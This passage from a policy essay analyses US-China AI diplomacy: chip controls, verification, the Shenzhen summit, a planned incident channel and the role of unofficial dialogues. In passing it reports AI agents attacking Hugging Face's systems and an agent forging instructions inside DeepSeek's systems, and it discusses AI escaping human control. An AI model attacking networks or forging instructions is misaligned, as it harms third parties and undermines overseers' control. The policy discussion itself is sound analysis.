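American policy in November gave them more reason for suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models,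 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The controls make agreement harder but not impossible. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea, although both governments expected to remain adversaries. A speaker at the Shanghai conference offered that agreement as a model for AI. It worked because each navy could see whether the other was following the rules and neither had to give up any ships.

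Chinese negotiators also have an interest in presenting the controls as the main obstacle, because removing them would strengthen Chinese companies immediately, while a promise about safety would take effect later. Graylin suggests a trial in which Washington conditionally removes a few non-sensitive companies from its lists. It could put them back if China failed to meet the conditions.

### Does a shared danger give both sides a reason to agree?

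An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in California could damage Chinese networks as easily as American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, argues in Graylin and colleagues' report that China and the United States have the most to lose from unsafe AI and should coordinate on the risks they share. She points out that defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model during the attack on Hugging Face, after an American model had refused to help.

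Both countries face the danger, but only the winner gets the reward. Trump, whose own term is "super intelligence" (SI), said in November that "Whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes this may accept a considerable risk of disaster for a better chance of winning. Even if both leaders would prefer that both slow down, each might do better still by continuing in secret while the other stops. Fear of losing control outweighs that temptation only if a leader expects his own laboratories to cause the disaster, and it is much easier to expect that of the other country's laboratories.

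The shared-danger argument is therefore strongest for measures that don't weaken either side's position in the race, such as warning each other about accidents. It is weaker as a reason to stop training. But Yao and Zeng doubt that anyone can control a superintelligence, and if they are right, nobody wins the race by building one first. Persuading both governments of that would do more to bring about an agreement than another general warning about risk.

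Graylin concluded in July that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support in China, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI had better prospects. He may well be right about regulators and companies, but Xi raised human control of AI with Trump in November, so the subject is acceptable to China's top leaders.

### The difficulty of verification

A secret training run is harder to detect than a missile test. It takes place in data centers that also run ordinary business software, and the finished model fits on a few disks. An inspector would need to know where the advanced chips are and what they have been used for.

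In China's case, many of these chips are abroad. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories still train their leading models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they reach through partners in other countries. Inspectors who visited only data centres in China would miss that work. However, the foreign operators can see who rents their machines and for how long, so they can notice a large training run. If the new American rule pushes Chinese companies onto Huawei's chips at home, the United States will probably know less about what they are training.

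Testing finished models is easier, particularly when the developer publishes the weights. American evaluators can download an open Chinese model and examine it without asking permission, but Chinese evaluators can't do the same with Anthropic's or OpenAI's best systems. An agreement to exchange test results would therefore give China more new information than it would give the United States. Because these tests happen after training, they also couldn't prevent a dangerous training run.

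Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but researchers have not yet agreed on a measure of how close a model is to escaping human control. A more modest proposal at the conference was that both countries use the same test suites and recognise each other's results. They could start doing this while measurement methods improve, but it would not be enough to enforce a pause.

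### From Washington to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to slow down. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) reported on 21 September that the two countries' teams had discussed AI during trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington. At the summit, the governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

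On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents. But public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

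Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. In Xinhua's official Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the *anquan* risks of AI, and always keep it under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for closer cooperation, along with agriculture and energy. The account does not mention a slowdown, model testing or an agreement on military AI.

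The White House had not published its own account of the summit by the following day, when CNA's analysis *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, so the American version comes mostly from interviews and a press conference. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits on the technology but had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

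Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed on military AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. In one version, people should take part in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, AI should not start a major military operation on its own. A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

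Even the broader version would achieve only a little of what Zeng and Yao want. It extends Xi and President Biden's November 2024 agreement that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Both restrict how militaries use AI, so neither would stop a company from training a system it could not control.

The governments also disagree about who should write the rules. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His position is compatible with guardrails agreed between the two countries, but China has long preferred to make rules through the United Nations. In July, China also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 28 other countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The organisation focuses on training and infrastructure for developing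 countries, so it is a poor forum for setting limits on American and Chinese laboratories.

Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. He made the comment in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a Global Times article. The Global Times is a Party newspaper with every reason to publish this view, but Bessent described American policy in much the same way. Such an arrangement could still produce useful warnings about accidents, but it would not lead to a joint slowdown, because that would require the United States to risk its advantage.

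### What the unofficial dialogues have contributed

Researchers had discussed many of these ideas with foreign counterparts before the two governments took them up. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Zeng and Zhang Yaqin advised on the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio led after the Bletchley summit. The International Dialogues were discussing red lines almost a year before CnAISDA included them in its launch proposal, and Yao and Xue took part in both the dialogues and CnAISDA. This is good evidence that the dialogues influenced CnAISDA.

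Their influence on Xi and Trump is much harder to establish. Trade and finance officials have been prominent in the talks. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, the Chinese officials at the Shenzhen meeting included the finance and foreign ministers and the head of the state planning commission, but nobody from CnAISDA. The planning commission may be a link, since Singer and colleagues think it may have been the department that backed CnAISDA. The incident channel also resembles a proposal from the Shanghai conference two months earlier, but officials who had just seen OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face could have thought of it themselves.

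Researchers could now help make the channel work. Somebody has to decide whether an agent that forges instructions inside DeepSeek's own systems counts as a serious incident, or whether it must reach a foreign network first. The proposal in Shanghai included a shared classification of incidents, a standard report, and thresholds for urgent attention. Evaluators at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and their American counterparts could draft all three without either country slowing down.
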